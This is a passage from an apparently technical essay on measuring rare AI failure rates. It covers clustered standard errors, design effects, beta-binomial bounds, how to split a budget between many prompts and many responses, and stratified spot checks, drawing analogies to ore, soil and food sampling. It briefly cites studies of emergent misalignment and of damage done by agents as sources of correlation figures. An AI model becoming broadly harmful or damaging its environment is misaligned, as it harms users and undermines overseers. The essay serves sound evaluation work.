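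Milletarì and Kundu split the variance in a way that makes the weakness of the deep test easy to see. If τ² is the variance of the elicitation probability from one situation to another, and w is the average variance of a response within a situation, then

variance of the estimate = τ²/b + w/(bm)

More responses per situation shrink only the second term. In the example, τ² and w are both about 0.0005, so with 100 responses per situation the second term is about a hundredth of the first. Unlimited responses to the same 30 situations would lower the standard error only from 0.410 to 0.408 percentage points. Reducing it much further would require more situations, though adding a situation may take more resources than generating another response to an existing one.

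This applies when the 30 situations represent a larger population. Milletarì and Kundu note that if the claim is only about a fixed benchmark, repeated attempts can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator likes, because there are no unseen tasks to be uncertain about.

Clustering depends on how the evaluator sampled as well as on whether outcomes are correlated, a point that *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) credits to the econometrician Abadie and co-workers. The wide test draws from the same 20 faulty situations as the deep one, but it draws each trial separately from the whole population, so its trials are independent.

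### Standard errors that allow for clusters

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method from the social sciences for language-model tests, the clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each score, adds up these differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares:

clustered standard error ≈ (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total difference)²)

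When outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative differences largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When they agree, the differences add up to large totals, which increase the standard error. The method assumes that clusters are independent of one another, but it doesn't require a value for ρ or clusters of equal size.

Miller computed clustered standard errors for results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which means a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate questions. The evaluator should average the answers to each question,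 then compute the standard error from those averages.

A deep test that happens to include one faulty situation might record 50 failures in 3,000 responses. The ordinary 95% interval then runs from 1.2% to 2.1%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. The clustered interval runs from −1.5% to 4.9%, which includes the true rate, although a failure rate can't be negative. When a deep test records no failures, all responses have the same score, so the clustered standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%. This happens in 94% of tests, so the nominal 95% interval can contain the true rate in at most 6% of tests.

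Clustered standard errors are also too small, on average, when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite the econometricians Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and say that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

Anglin tested a correction that widens intervals more when there are fewer clusters. It multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This reduces the effective sample size by about 8% with 30 clusters and by half with five. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, intervals based on the effective sample size alone contained the true value 93.0% of the time, and the correction raised this to 94.7%. However, the simulated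 classifier was wrong on one text in ten, and ρ was about 0.1.

For rare failures, neither the correction nor the minimum of 50 is enough. In the running example, a deep test of 50 random situations would still miss all 20 faulty ones 90% of the time. Precision depends on how many clusters contain failures, much as it depends on the number of failures when trials are independent.

Using the same prompts for every model helps when comparing them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) took eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four models. If two models tend to fail on the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels out of the difference in their failure rates. The analysis keeps this benefit only if resampling keeps all the models' responses to a prompt together.

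### Bounds for rare, clustered failures

A beta-binomial model describes the clusters directly by assuming that each situation has its own elicitation probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that responses within a situation are independent given that probability. Here the beta distribution describes real differences between situations, whereas in the previous section it described an evaluator's beliefs about one failure rate. The failure rate p and the correlation ρ determine the distribution's parameters a and b, since p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The evaluator finds the values of p and ρ that best fit the number of failures in each situation, and the interval for p contains the rates that fit nearly as well.

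Kaur recommends this model, or a related regression method, over putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The formula's guarantee depends on exact binomial probabilities for a whole number of independent trials. An effective sample size is usually not a whole number, and it reproduces only the variance of the estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) also distinguishes between matching a variance and replacing the sample size in a guarantee.

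Populations with the same effective sample size can have different chances of a clean test. In the running example, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a ρ of 0.5, the deep test is clean 94% of the time. A beta-binomial population with the same rate and ρ would also have an effective sample size of about 60, but the deep test would be clean 86% of the time. The beta distribution includes many situations with small elicitation probabilities, and 100 responses catch failures in some of them. A bound computed from the effective sample size alone therefore cannot be exact for both populations.

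The shortcut also relies on an estimate of ρ, which may be badly wrong when failures are few. Suppose a deep test finds two failures, each in a different situation. The usual estimate of ρ is slightly negative, so the evaluator sets it to zero, takes the effective sample size to be 3,000 and reports an upper bound of 0.21%. But the test covered only 30 situations, so it may have missed a rarer kind in which the model fails half the time. Anglin uses the effective sample size in two approximate intervals, with good results in simulation, but for errors about a hundred times as common as the failures here.

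With no failures, the data contain no information about ρ, so the evaluator can assume several values of ρ and publish the bound for each. The table gives upper 95% bounds on the failure rate after a deep test with no failures, under the beta-binomial model and under a pattern like the running example, in which some situations share one failure rate and the rest never fail.

| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial model | Some situations equally faulty, the rest perfect |
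|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.44% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The choice of statistical model matters almost as much as the choice of ρ. If 5% of situations failed half the time, the failure rate would be 2.5%, and a deep test would still find no failures about a fifth of the time. The beta-binomial bound of 1.9% would then be too low.

A safer bound doesn't require a value for ρ. The chance that all the responses in a random cluster are clean can't exceed the chance that a single one is clean, which is 1 − p. The chance that all b clusters are clean is therefore at most (1 − p)^b. This gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/b), the same as if each cluster were one trial. For 30 situations the bound is 9.5%, whatever the pattern of failures. This is far too pessimistic if failures are spread evenly, but we can't tell from a test with no failures whether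 they are.

The same calculation applies to published tests with very few prompts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Before that training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 responses, 50 to each of eight questions. If the 400 responses were independent, the upper bound would be 0.75%. With eight clusters it is 31%, and even that bound assumes the eight questions are a random sample. Nadaf's analysis uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, because treating responses to one prompt as independent would inflate the sample size.

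### Measured values of ρ

An evaluator who can't estimate ρ may want to borrow a value. Recent studies measured it for quite different behaviours. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers refusals of biological research prompts, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) covers how often Google's Gemini models are sycophantic, or tell users what they want to hear. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) recorded whether models name an individual when a user asks for, say, the best estate agent in a city. *Unsatz* (2026) tested whether AI agents can solve simulated problems of scientific discovery, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) asked models questions about industrial maintenance, building many questions from each rule.

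| Source | Behaviour | Cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench* | Refusing a biological research prompt | Prompt | 0.022 |
| *No Task Fails Every Time* | Damage done by an agent | One model on one task | 0.124 and 0.212 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Sycophancy | Prompt | 0.171 |
| Żatuchin | Naming an individual professional | Prompt | 0.258 |
| *Unsatz* | Solving a discovery problem | One agent on one problem | 0.45 to 0.69 |
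| *DiagnosticIQ* | Answering a maintenance question correctly | Rule | 0.87 to 0.91 |

These correlations made the effective sample sizes much smaller than the raw counts. The 8,830 responses in *The Granularity Gap* were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and Żatuchin's 2,400 were equivalent to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* had about 45 questions per rule and a design effect of about 40, which increased the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

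*Unsatz* also shows what a high ρ means in practice. Two of its agents attempted each problem three times. A repeat attempt succeeded 70% of the time when the first had succeeded and 6% of the time when the first had not. This 64-point difference is close to the ρ of 0.66 and 0.69 for those agents.

The figures for agent damage are the most relevant here, but they are unstable. The estimate is 0.212 across 100 model-task pairs and rises to 0.306 among the seven pairs with any damage. In the separate development data it is 0.124 overall, but the raw estimate for the 13 pairs with damage was negative, and the software set it to zero. *No Task Fails Every Time* treats the zero as a failure to detect differences between tasks, not as proof that there are none. The paper also declines to compare its values with the 0.48 reported for another agent test, ClawsBench, partly because that figure describes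 continuous scores rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

In one set of 1,000 documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* reports an effective sample size of 217 when the threshold was the median score and 621 when it was the 95th percentile. A ρ estimated for average harmfulness, or for a common fault, may therefore be a poor guide to the ρ for a rare fault.

The mix of models also affects ρ. The studies of refusals, sycophancy and naming pool several models' responses to each prompt, and responses from different models probably agree less than repeated responses from one model. This may partly explain the low figure in *RefusalBench*. The variance between prompts in *RefusalBench* is 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which would give a ρ of about 0.11 if the only other variation were the randomness of single responses.

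A tiny ρ can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on 12,032 questions from only 14 subjects. For one pair of models, the score differences had a ρ of 0.0002 within subjects, yet the design effect was 1.19.

### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

The Claude 2 model card example from the previous section had 4 flagged prompts out of 328, and 1,640 responses in all. It is easy to mix up the two units. Dividing the 4 by the 1,640 gives 0.24%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.07% to 0.62%. But this is neither a rate per prompt nor a rate per response, because it divides a number of prompts by a number of responses.

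According to Kaur's account of the card, the model misbehaved in about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case. If it had done so on all four prompts, it would have given about ten harmful responses, or 0.61%, almost at the top of the mistaken interval. With a ρ of about 0.5 and five responses per prompt, the design effect would be 3, so the 1,640 responses would provide about as much information as 550 independent ones.

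The correct rate per prompt, 4 in 328, also depends on the number of responses. If one harmful response is enough to flag a prompt, a prompt that fails a tenth of the time has a 10% chance of being flagged after one response and a 41% chance after five. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) instead labelled each prompt by the majority of 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a single response matched that label 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three responses per prompt. This may be enough to find a model's usual behaviour, but a majority rule would almost always count a prompt that fails a tenth of the time as safe.

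## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth and depth

The wide test does so well in the running example partly because a new situation costs nothing extra. In practice, a new situation can cost far more than another response. An engineer may spend days building a simulated office for an AI agent, which can then run through it again for less than a dollar. When situations are that expensive, an evaluator has good reason to take several responses in each, and can calculate roughly how many.

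### The best depth for a given cost

Suppose the evaluator draws k random situations (k no longer counts failures) and takes m responses in each. The variance from the previous section, p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], rearranges to

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]

As before, extra responses in the same situations reduce only the second term.

Now let each situation cost c₁ to find or build, and each response c₂ to generate and judge. A budget of C pays for k = C/(c₁ + c₂m) situations, so

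variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/C × (c₁ + c₂m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the last two factors leaves two terms that depend on m: c₂ρm, which rises with depth, and c₁(1 − ρ)/m, which falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for m gives the best depth:

m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator whose budget doubles should test twice as many situations at the same depth. The failure rate affects the recommended depth only by changing ρ.

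If a situation uses 25 times as much of the budget as a response, the best depth is √25 = 5 responses per situation when ρ is 0.5, and √(25 × 99), or about 50, when ρ is 0.01. The table shows what a budget of 3,000 units would achieve if each response uses one unit and each situation uses 25. The columns for ρ = 0.5 describe the running example. In the last column, the overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the failures are spread over about 910 of the 10,000 situations, each with a failure rate of 1.1%.

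| Responses per situation | Situations | Total responses | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 | Chance of no failures, ρ = 0.5 | Standard error, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 0.29 points | 89% | 0.29 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.24 points | 82% | 0.14 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.36 points | 92% | 0.09 points |
| 100 | 24 | 2,400 | 0.46 points | 95% | 0.09 points |

In the running example, even the best of these designs has a standard error more than twice the failure rate of 0.1%. Choosing the depth well can't make up for having only 100 situations.

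The evaluator rarely knows ρ beforehand, and a small pilot that finds no failures can't be used to estimate it. If the evaluator guesses wrong and takes 50 responses per situation when 5 would be best, the variance roughly doubles. Taking 5 when 50 would be best nearly triples it. A compromise of 15 raises the variance by only 19% where 5 is best and by 36% where 50 is best. If the aim is just to see at least one failure, the best depths change little, from 5 to 4 and from 50 to about 60.

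When situations are free, the formula gives a depth of zero. The evaluator has to take at least one response per situation, so one is best. With ρ at 0.5, one response remains best until a situation costs about twice as much as a response.

### Chat prompts and agent environments

Prompts from a log of real conversations cost almost nothing, so it is best to sample one response to each, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Prompts that an expert has to write can justify more responses each. If a prompt takes $20 of the expert's time and a response costs two cents to generate and have a model judge, the cost ratio is 1,000, and the best depth at a ρ of 0.5 is about 32 responses per prompt. If a person has to judge each response at a cost of $4, the ratio drops to 5 and the best depth to 2.

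The cost of judging matters just as much for agents. Suppose an environment costs $200 to build and each run costs 50 cents, the upper end of the prices quoted earlier for computer-using agents. *No Task Fails Every Time* found a ρ of about 0.2 for agent damage in its main data. If checking is automatic and its cost is negligible, the best depth is √(400 × 4) = 40 runs per environment. If a person reads the record of each run, at a cost of $7.50 per run, the best depth falls to 10.

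An evaluator who can't add environments can only run each one more times. If runs in the same environment have a correlation ρ of 0.2, repeating an environment gives at most as much information as five independent runs, so 40 environments give at most as much as 200, however many times the agent repeats them.

Miller derives the same variance formula by asking how many answers to take per question when the questions already exist. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a ρ of 1/3. Taking a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. These reductions assume that the extra answers are added to the existing test. If the total number of answers is fixed, taking two answers to each of half as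 many questions increases the variance by a third.

On some tests, a single query can be as informative as unlimited repeated samples of the same question. If the model has to answer with one word and does no written reasoning first, the evaluator can read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and Miller recommends scoring that probability directly. This eliminates the within-question variance. It would be useful for a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, but most harmful behaviour involves many words or actions.

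Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, to make every answer to a prompt the same. In a true-or-false version of the example, this turns each question into a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score. For rare failures, this bias is a greater concern than the variance, because a prompt that fails once in a thousand responses will usually look safe when the model always picks the most likely word.

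### Gy's objection to grab samples

People who sample ore and soil were comparing many small samples with a few large ones long before AI evaluators were. Pierre Gy developed the main theory between 1950 and 1975. Mining and cement companies adopted it early because a misleading sample can lead to a wrong decision about an enormous tonnage.

Gy mainly criticized the grab sample, such as a scoop from the top of a pile or a jar filled from the tap at the bottom of a drum. According to *A Primer for Sampling Solids, Liquids, and Gases*, he defined it as the art of taking increments from wherever the batch is easiest to reach. He first objected that the accessible part may differ from the rest. Every part of the batch should have the same chance of being sampled, but a scoop from the top can't include anything from the bottom. A tester who types whatever prompts come to mind has the same problem.

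The other objection applies even if the sampler chooses the spot at random. Neighbouring particles tend to be alike, because heavy grains sink and material from one source stays together, so a big scoop from one place contains less information than its weight suggests. Gy separated the resulting errors. The fundamental error is what would remain if the sampler could pick every particle individually at random. The grouping and segregation error is the extra from taking particles in clumps. In the notation of Minkkinen and Esbensen (2019), in *Sampling of particulate materials with significant spatial heterogeneity*, the two are related by

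variance of the grouping and segregation error = Y × Z × variance of the fundamental error

Y depends on clump size and is almost exactly m − 1 for a large lot divided into clumps of m particles. Z measures segregation on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the two errors gives the fundamental variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)Z, which is the design effect with Z in place of ρ.

Minkkinen and Esbensen simulated sampling from strings of 10,000 equal particles, of which 1,000 contained the valuable material. They arranged the particles in several patterns, from random to extremely clustered, and drew increments of 1 to 5,000 neighbouring particles. In the random string, larger increments reduced the variance as the binomial distribution predicts. In the others, clustering increased the variance by amounts that followed no simple rule.

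In the extreme case, all 1,000 valuable particles lie in one block, so 100 neighbouring particles will nearly always be all valuable or all worthless. An estimate from those 100 has a standard error of about 30 percentage points, the same as an estimate from a single particle. Picking 100 particles separately would reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

In ore, the similarity between particles usually fades with distance, so Z changes with the size of the clump, and Minkkinen and Esbensen warn that an experiment at one increment size can't predict the error at another. Repeated responses to one prompt are simpler to handle. The tenth response is as closely related to the first as the second is, so one value of ρ works for every depth. Prompts written as variations on a theme are more like ore, because responses to close rewordings probably agree more than responses to distant ones.

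Gy's followers state his conclusion in very strong terms. *Sampling—is not gambling!* (Esbensen and Wagner, 2015) calls for the rejection of grab sampling altogether. In *The Critical Role of Sampling*, published in The Analytical Scientist, Esbensen writes that grab sampling is "always wrong" and that only a composite of increments from the whole lot will do. He also argues that people can judge whether a sample is representative only by how it was taken, not by its size or contents. The same is true of a set of 3,000 prompts. But the blanket ban on grab sampling assumes that the sampler wants the average of the lot, so it doesn't apply to a tester who only wants to show that a model can fail. That tester does better to start with the prompts most likely to cause a failure.

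### Thirty increments in one sample

Environmental agencies in the United States use a version of Gy's approach called incremental sampling methodology. A field crew marks out the area a decision will cover, takes small scoops of soil at 30 to 100 points across it, and mixes them into one sample for the laboratory. The crew then repeats this at new points, usually until it has three samples. The average of the three results estimates the average contamination, and the differences between them show how far off that estimate might be.

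The main saving is in laboratory work. *Hot Spots* (Crumbling, 2014) describes a real project that divided a site into square cells, 175 feet on a side, and planned one ordinary sample at the centre of each. That design would reliably detect a circular patch of contamination only if its radius was at least 105 feet, which would make the patch larger than a cell. Mixing 36 evenly spaced increments from each cell into one sample would have left the laboratory with the same number of samples to analyse, and at least one increment would have landed in 95% of patches with a radius of 17.5 feet. The patches in the two cases differ in area by a factor of about 36. Crumbling describes the improvement as cutting the chance of missing a hot spot by a factor of 32, but the figures compare the sizes of patch that each design can detect, not the chances of missing one.

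If one of the 36 increments in a mixed sample comes from a contaminated patch, the other 35 dilute it, and the laboratory measures only a slightly higher average. Crumbling accepts this because US risk assessments use the average concentration a person is exposed to over time, and the mixed sample includes the hot spot in about the right proportion. However, the sample doesn't show where the hot spot is.

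The Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC) publishes guidance on the method, and its *Appendix B. Statistical Simulation Studies* tests how well the method works. The simulations measure coverage, the share of repeated tests in which an upper 95% bound lies at or above the true average. The usual bound uses Student's t distribution, and with three mixed samples it lies 2.9 standard errors above the estimate. ITRC measures how uneven the contamination is by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

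In one set of simulations, ITRC drew each increment from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. With three samples of 100 increments each, the bound covered the true average 94% of the time at a coefficient of variation of 1, 89% at 4 and 84% at 7. The rows labelled 30 increments show almost the same coverage, at 93%, 89% and 84%. That label is probably a mistake, because at a coefficient of 1 the bounds that exceeded the true average did so by a mean of 16% in both sets of rows, and with only 30 increments the excess should be nearly twice as large.

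A second set of simulations, which used maps, doesn't have this problem. ITRC divided two areas, each ten metres square, into 10,000 cells and filled them with concentrations modelled on explosive residues at real sites. It then ran each design 2,000 times.

| Design | Points sampled | Laboratory measurements | Coverage, coefficient of variation 1.1 | Coverage, coefficient of variation 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
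| 9 separate samples | 9 | 9 | 86% | 56% |
| 30 separate samples | 30 | 30 | 87% | 68% |
| 100 separate samples | 100 | 100 | 92% | 85% |
| 3 mixes of 30 increments | 90 | 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 3 mixes of 100 increments | 300 | 3 | 94% | 91% |

On the more uneven site, three mixes of 30 samples each did about as well as 100 samples measured separately, and much better than nine. Coverage there depended mostly on how many points the crew visited. Mixing let the laboratory make 3 measurements instead of 100, but did not provide more information per point.

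Coverage is lower on uneven sites because most sets of increments miss the few very contaminated cells. The results are too low and agree closely, so the crew gets both a low estimate and a small standard error. ITRC found that among tests where the bound was too low, it was furthest below the true average when the samples agreed best. A language model test that finds no failures is the extreme case, since the estimate and the standard error are both zero.

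ITRC also tried a more cautious bound, based on Chebyshev's inequality, which lies 4.5 standard errors above the estimate. On the uneven site, it raised the coverage of three mixes of 100 from 91% to 95%, but it was looser. When it exceeded the true average, it did so by an average of 85%, compared with 59% for the t bound.

### Where the comparison with soil breaks down

Each extra soil increment adds little to the cost because the laboratory measures 30 or 100 of them at once. An evaluator can't combine 100 responses and measure their average harmfulness, so a person or an automated grader has to judge each one, and c₂ in the cost formula applies to every response. Judging responses individually does let the evaluator trace each failure to the prompt that caused it and investigate it afterwards.

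Food testers have taken mixing further. Kealey, Elementi and colleagues (2026), in *Validating aggregative soil sampling using bootie and drag swabs*, collected soil from commercial fields by walking in absorbent boot covers or dragging a cloth along the ground. They found *E. coli* in 173 of 192 swabs but only 21 of 48 soil grabs. Swabbing lets one laboratory test cover a long walk, but testing language models has no obvious equivalent.

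Mixing isn't always best, even for physical materials. *Mycotoxin Analysis of Grain via Dust Sampling* describes a study by Focker and colleagues of how best to spend a fixed budget on testing grain for fungal toxins. With a budget of €500 to test a 100-tonne batch of wheat for one toxin, the most cost-effective plan tested each increment separately with a cheap strip, and led to the right decision 89.7% of the time. Judging model outputs one at a time with an inexpensive automatic judge is closer to this design than to the soil method.

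The largest difference is in how uneven the quantity is. If each response scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is √999, or about 32. The most uneven case that ITRC simulated had a coefficient of 7, which corresponds to a failure rate of 1 in 50. An evaluator who copied the soil design, with three batches of 100 random responses from the running example, would see no failures 74% of the time and would then calculate a t bound of zero. The number of increments that works for soil therefore doesn't show how many are needed for rare failures, and the t bound is unreliable for them. The exact methods for counts described earlier are safer.

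Crumbling points out that showing that hardly any of a site's soil exceeds a limit is much harder than showing that the average is below it. To claim with 99% confidence that 99% of possible samples comply, a crew would need 459 separate samples, all below the limit. The same calculation applies to a language model with no observed failures. Mixing soil increments together can't reduce the number of samples needed, because one bad increment would disappear into the average.

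### Localised contamination in food

Food inspectors face a problem more like the evaluator's. They want to know whether a field or batch contains a dangerous bacterium anywhere, and contamination is often limited to one or two small spots.

*A Validated Preharvest Sampling Simulation* (Quintanilla Portillo, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) modelled tests of leafy greens before harvest. Commercial buyers often require a negative result from 60 small grabs of produce, mixed into one sample. The simulated field was one acre, with a single heavily contaminated spot, such as an animal might leave, covering 0.3% of the area. With 60 randomly placed grabs of 3 grams, the field passed the test about 85% of the time. With 1,200 grabs, it passed about 5% of the time. Treating each grab as an independent draw gives nearly the same figures, 85% and 4%. The contaminated share of the field is close to the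 share of faulty situations in the running example, 0.2%.

The larger test collected 20 times as much produce from 20 times as many places, and its improvement came from the number of places. Each gram inside the contaminated spot held about 1,000 bacteria, so a single 3-gram grab there was already almost certain to test positive, and a heavier one would have added almost nothing.

The result was different when Quintanilla Portillo and colleagues spread the contamination thinly over the whole field, at about one bacterium per kilogram. They still took 60 grabs but made each one heavier. As the total sample rose from 150 to 1,200 grams, the chance that the field passed fell from about 85% to 30%, and the placement of the grabs made no difference. This corresponds to ρ = 0, where only the total number of responses matters.

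*Leafy Green Farm-to-Customer Process Model* gives the probability that a sample of M grams tests positive as 1 − e^(−CM), where C is the number of bacteria per gram at the place sampled. This is close to 1 even for a tiny sample when C is high, and roughly proportional to M when C is low. For a language model, the corresponding expression is 1 − (1 − r)^m, the chance that m responses to a prompt with elicitation probability r include at least one failure. Drawing more responses per prompt is therefore useful for prompts that elicit failures only occasionally, but the evaluator has to find those prompts first.

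Quintanilla Portillo and colleagues checked their model against six trials, each with 228 samples, in spinach plots that they had deliberately contaminated. All six results fell within the predicted ranges. The check is more convincing for concentrated contamination, where the model predicted between 1 and 19 positive samples and the trials found 3 and 7. For sporadic contamination, the predictions ranged from 0 to 228, so no result could have contradicted them.

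*Simulation Evaluation of Power of Sampling Plans to Detect Cronobacter* (2023) separates breadth from quantity more cleanly. It simulated taking a fixed total of 300 grams of powdered infant formula in anywhere from 1 to 22,000 grabs. For a recalled batch with contamination in 42% of the powder, taking 30 or more grabs brought the median chance of acceptance below 1%. But when only 1% of the powder in a second batch was contaminated, all four standard plans in the study accepted the batch more than half the time, including one that took 180 grabs of 25 grams each.

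If every grab from the contaminated 1% had tested positive, 180 grabs would have missed the problem only 16% of the time. But at the typical concentration there, a 25-gram grab contained about 0.1 bacteria on average, so roughly nine in ten such grabs would have tested negative. A model that fails rarely, and only in a few situations, is hard to test for the same reason. Sampling a few responses in each of many situations will reach the bad situations but usually yield good responses there, and concentrating the samples on a few situations will usually miss the bad ones.

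Breadth doesn't always help much. *Evaluation of the Impact of Skewness, Clustering, and Probe Sampling Plan* (2021) simulated tests for aflatoxin, a fungal poison, in containers of corn, with 5, 10 or 100 probes. Extra probes improved detection by only 1.8%, and only when the contaminated kernels lay in clusters of 1,000. The level of contamination affected the result far more. This test compares an average concentration with a legal limit, so missing a few clusters affects it less than it would affect a search for any contamination at all.

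The studies had different results on how to space the samples. In the infant formula simulation, samples at regular intervals were at least as good as random ones. In the leafy greens simulation, regular spacing missed the contaminated spot more often on average than random sampling and was less predictable. Quintanilla Portillo and colleagues suggest that the shape of the contamination explains the difference. Earlier theoretical work on formula modelled contamination that affected everything produced within a few minutes, which regular sampling along a production line is good at catching, but a round spot in a field can fall between the rows a sampler walks.

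An evaluator who takes every thousandth conversation from a log runs the same risk if failures follow a regular pattern in the traffic. Quintanilla Portillo and colleagues suggest dividing the field into equal parts and choosing a random point in each, which spreads the samples evenly without fixing the distance between them.

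## Stratified sampling and targeted spot checks

Dividing a field into equal parts and choosing a random point in each is a simple form of stratified sampling. The parts, or strata, don't have to be equal, and an evaluator can sample some far more heavily than others. This lets the evaluator concentrate on situations that look dangerous and still estimate a failure rate for the whole population.

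### The stratified estimate

The evaluator divides the population into strata that don't overlap and together cover everything, such as requests about medicines, requests about weapons and all other requests. Each stratum h has a share Wₕ of the population, which the evaluator has to know. The evaluator then draws a separate random sample of nₕ trials from each stratum, multiplies the failure rate in each sample by the stratum's share, and adds up the results:

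estimated failure rate = W₁ × (rate in sample 1) + W₂ × (rate in sample 2) + …

Multiplying a quantity by Wₕ multiplies its variance by Wₕ², and the samples are independent, so their variances add up. If pₕ is the true failure rate in stratum h, then

variance of the estimate = sum over strata of Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

The simplest way to divide the trials is proportional allocation, in which a stratum with 10% of the population gets 10% of the trials. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then the average of pₕ(1 − pₕ), weighted by each stratum's share of the population, divided by the total number of trials n. Differences between the strata no longer add to the variance, because every sample contains the same mix of strata. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates the textbook result that proportional allocation is at least as precise as simple random sampling,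 apart from small corrections for finite populations.

The gain is usually small for rare failures. Suppose the evaluator in the running example suspects 100 of the 10,000 situations, and these happen to include all 20 faulty ones. The model then fails on 10% of responses in the suspected stratum (20/100 × 1/2) and never in the remaining 99% of situations. Proportional allocation puts only 30 of the 3,000 responses in the suspected stratum. This lowers the standard error only from 0.058 to 0.055 percentage points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from that stratum and 30 responses are too few to reduce it much.

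### Turning a spot check into a rate

The evaluator could instead spend the whole budget on a spot check of the suspected stratum, with 100 responses in each of 30 randomly chosen situations. Each situation has a 0.8 probability of not being faulty, so the probability that the check includes no faulty situations is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. The same test on situations drawn from the whole population missed them 94% of the time.

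The spot check gives a failure rate of about 10%. Multiplying this by the stratum's 1% share gives 1 in 1,000, the true overall rate. The standard error of this contribution is 0.037 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the deep test over the whole population. Since the stratum has only 100 situations, the evaluator could take 30 responses in each. That would remove the uncertainty about which situations the test included and reduce the standard error to 0.004 points.

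This works because the evaluator uses judgement only to define the stratum, then selects situations within it at random. If the evaluator had picked the 30 most alarming of the 100, the result would apply only to those 30. The evaluator also has to define the stratum before seeing the results used in the estimate, because defining it around failures already found would make its failure rate artificially high.

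The calculation above also assumes that the remainder contributes nothing. The spot check provides no evidence for that.

*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to finding expressions of grievance in text. A dictionary gives every sentence a score, and the researchers sample separately from sentences scoring at least 0.30 and those scoring at most 0.05. The high-scoring sample shows how often the dictionary is right when it flags a sentence, and the low-scoring one shows how much it misses. Neither gives the overall frequency of grievances, and according to the paper, pooling them in an arbitrary mix "estimates no well-defined quantity". The researchers estimate the overall frequency with a third, uniform sample, or by reweighting to a stated population. Reweighting the first two samples alone would not be enough, because they exclude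 sentences scoring between 0.05 and 0.30.

Pooling the strata without weights can cause a very large error. If the evaluator in the running example samples 1,500 responses from the suspected stratum and 1,500 from the remainder, about 150 of the 3,000 will be failures. The unweighted rate is then 5%, which is 50 times the true rate, and a different split of the trials would give a different rate.

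### Neyman allocation

Jerzy Neyman published the best-known rule for dividing trials between strata in 1934. Let σₕ be the standard deviation of a single trial in stratum h, which is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) when each trial either passes or fails. The stratum then contributes Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ to the variance. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, calculate how much one more trial there would help:

Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ − Wₕ²σₕ²/(nₕ + 1) = Wₕ²σₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]

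If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a trial to it lowers the total variance. At the best allocation no such move helps, so the reductions are about equal. For large samples, this means that Wₕσₕ/nₕ is the same in every stratum, so the number of trials should be proportional to Wₕσₕ:

nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ/(sum of Wσ over all strata)

The variance is then (Σ Wₕσₕ)²/n. If a trial in stratum h costs cₕ, the best number of trials in that stratum is instead proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ. An evaluator comparing two models can choose a separate allocation for each, as *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) does for the treatment arms of an experiment.

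For rare failures, σₕ is close to √pₕ, so if failures are 100 times as common in one stratum as in another, the evaluator should sample the first 10 times as densely. Using the rule requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so the evaluator has to guess them or estimate them from a pilot.

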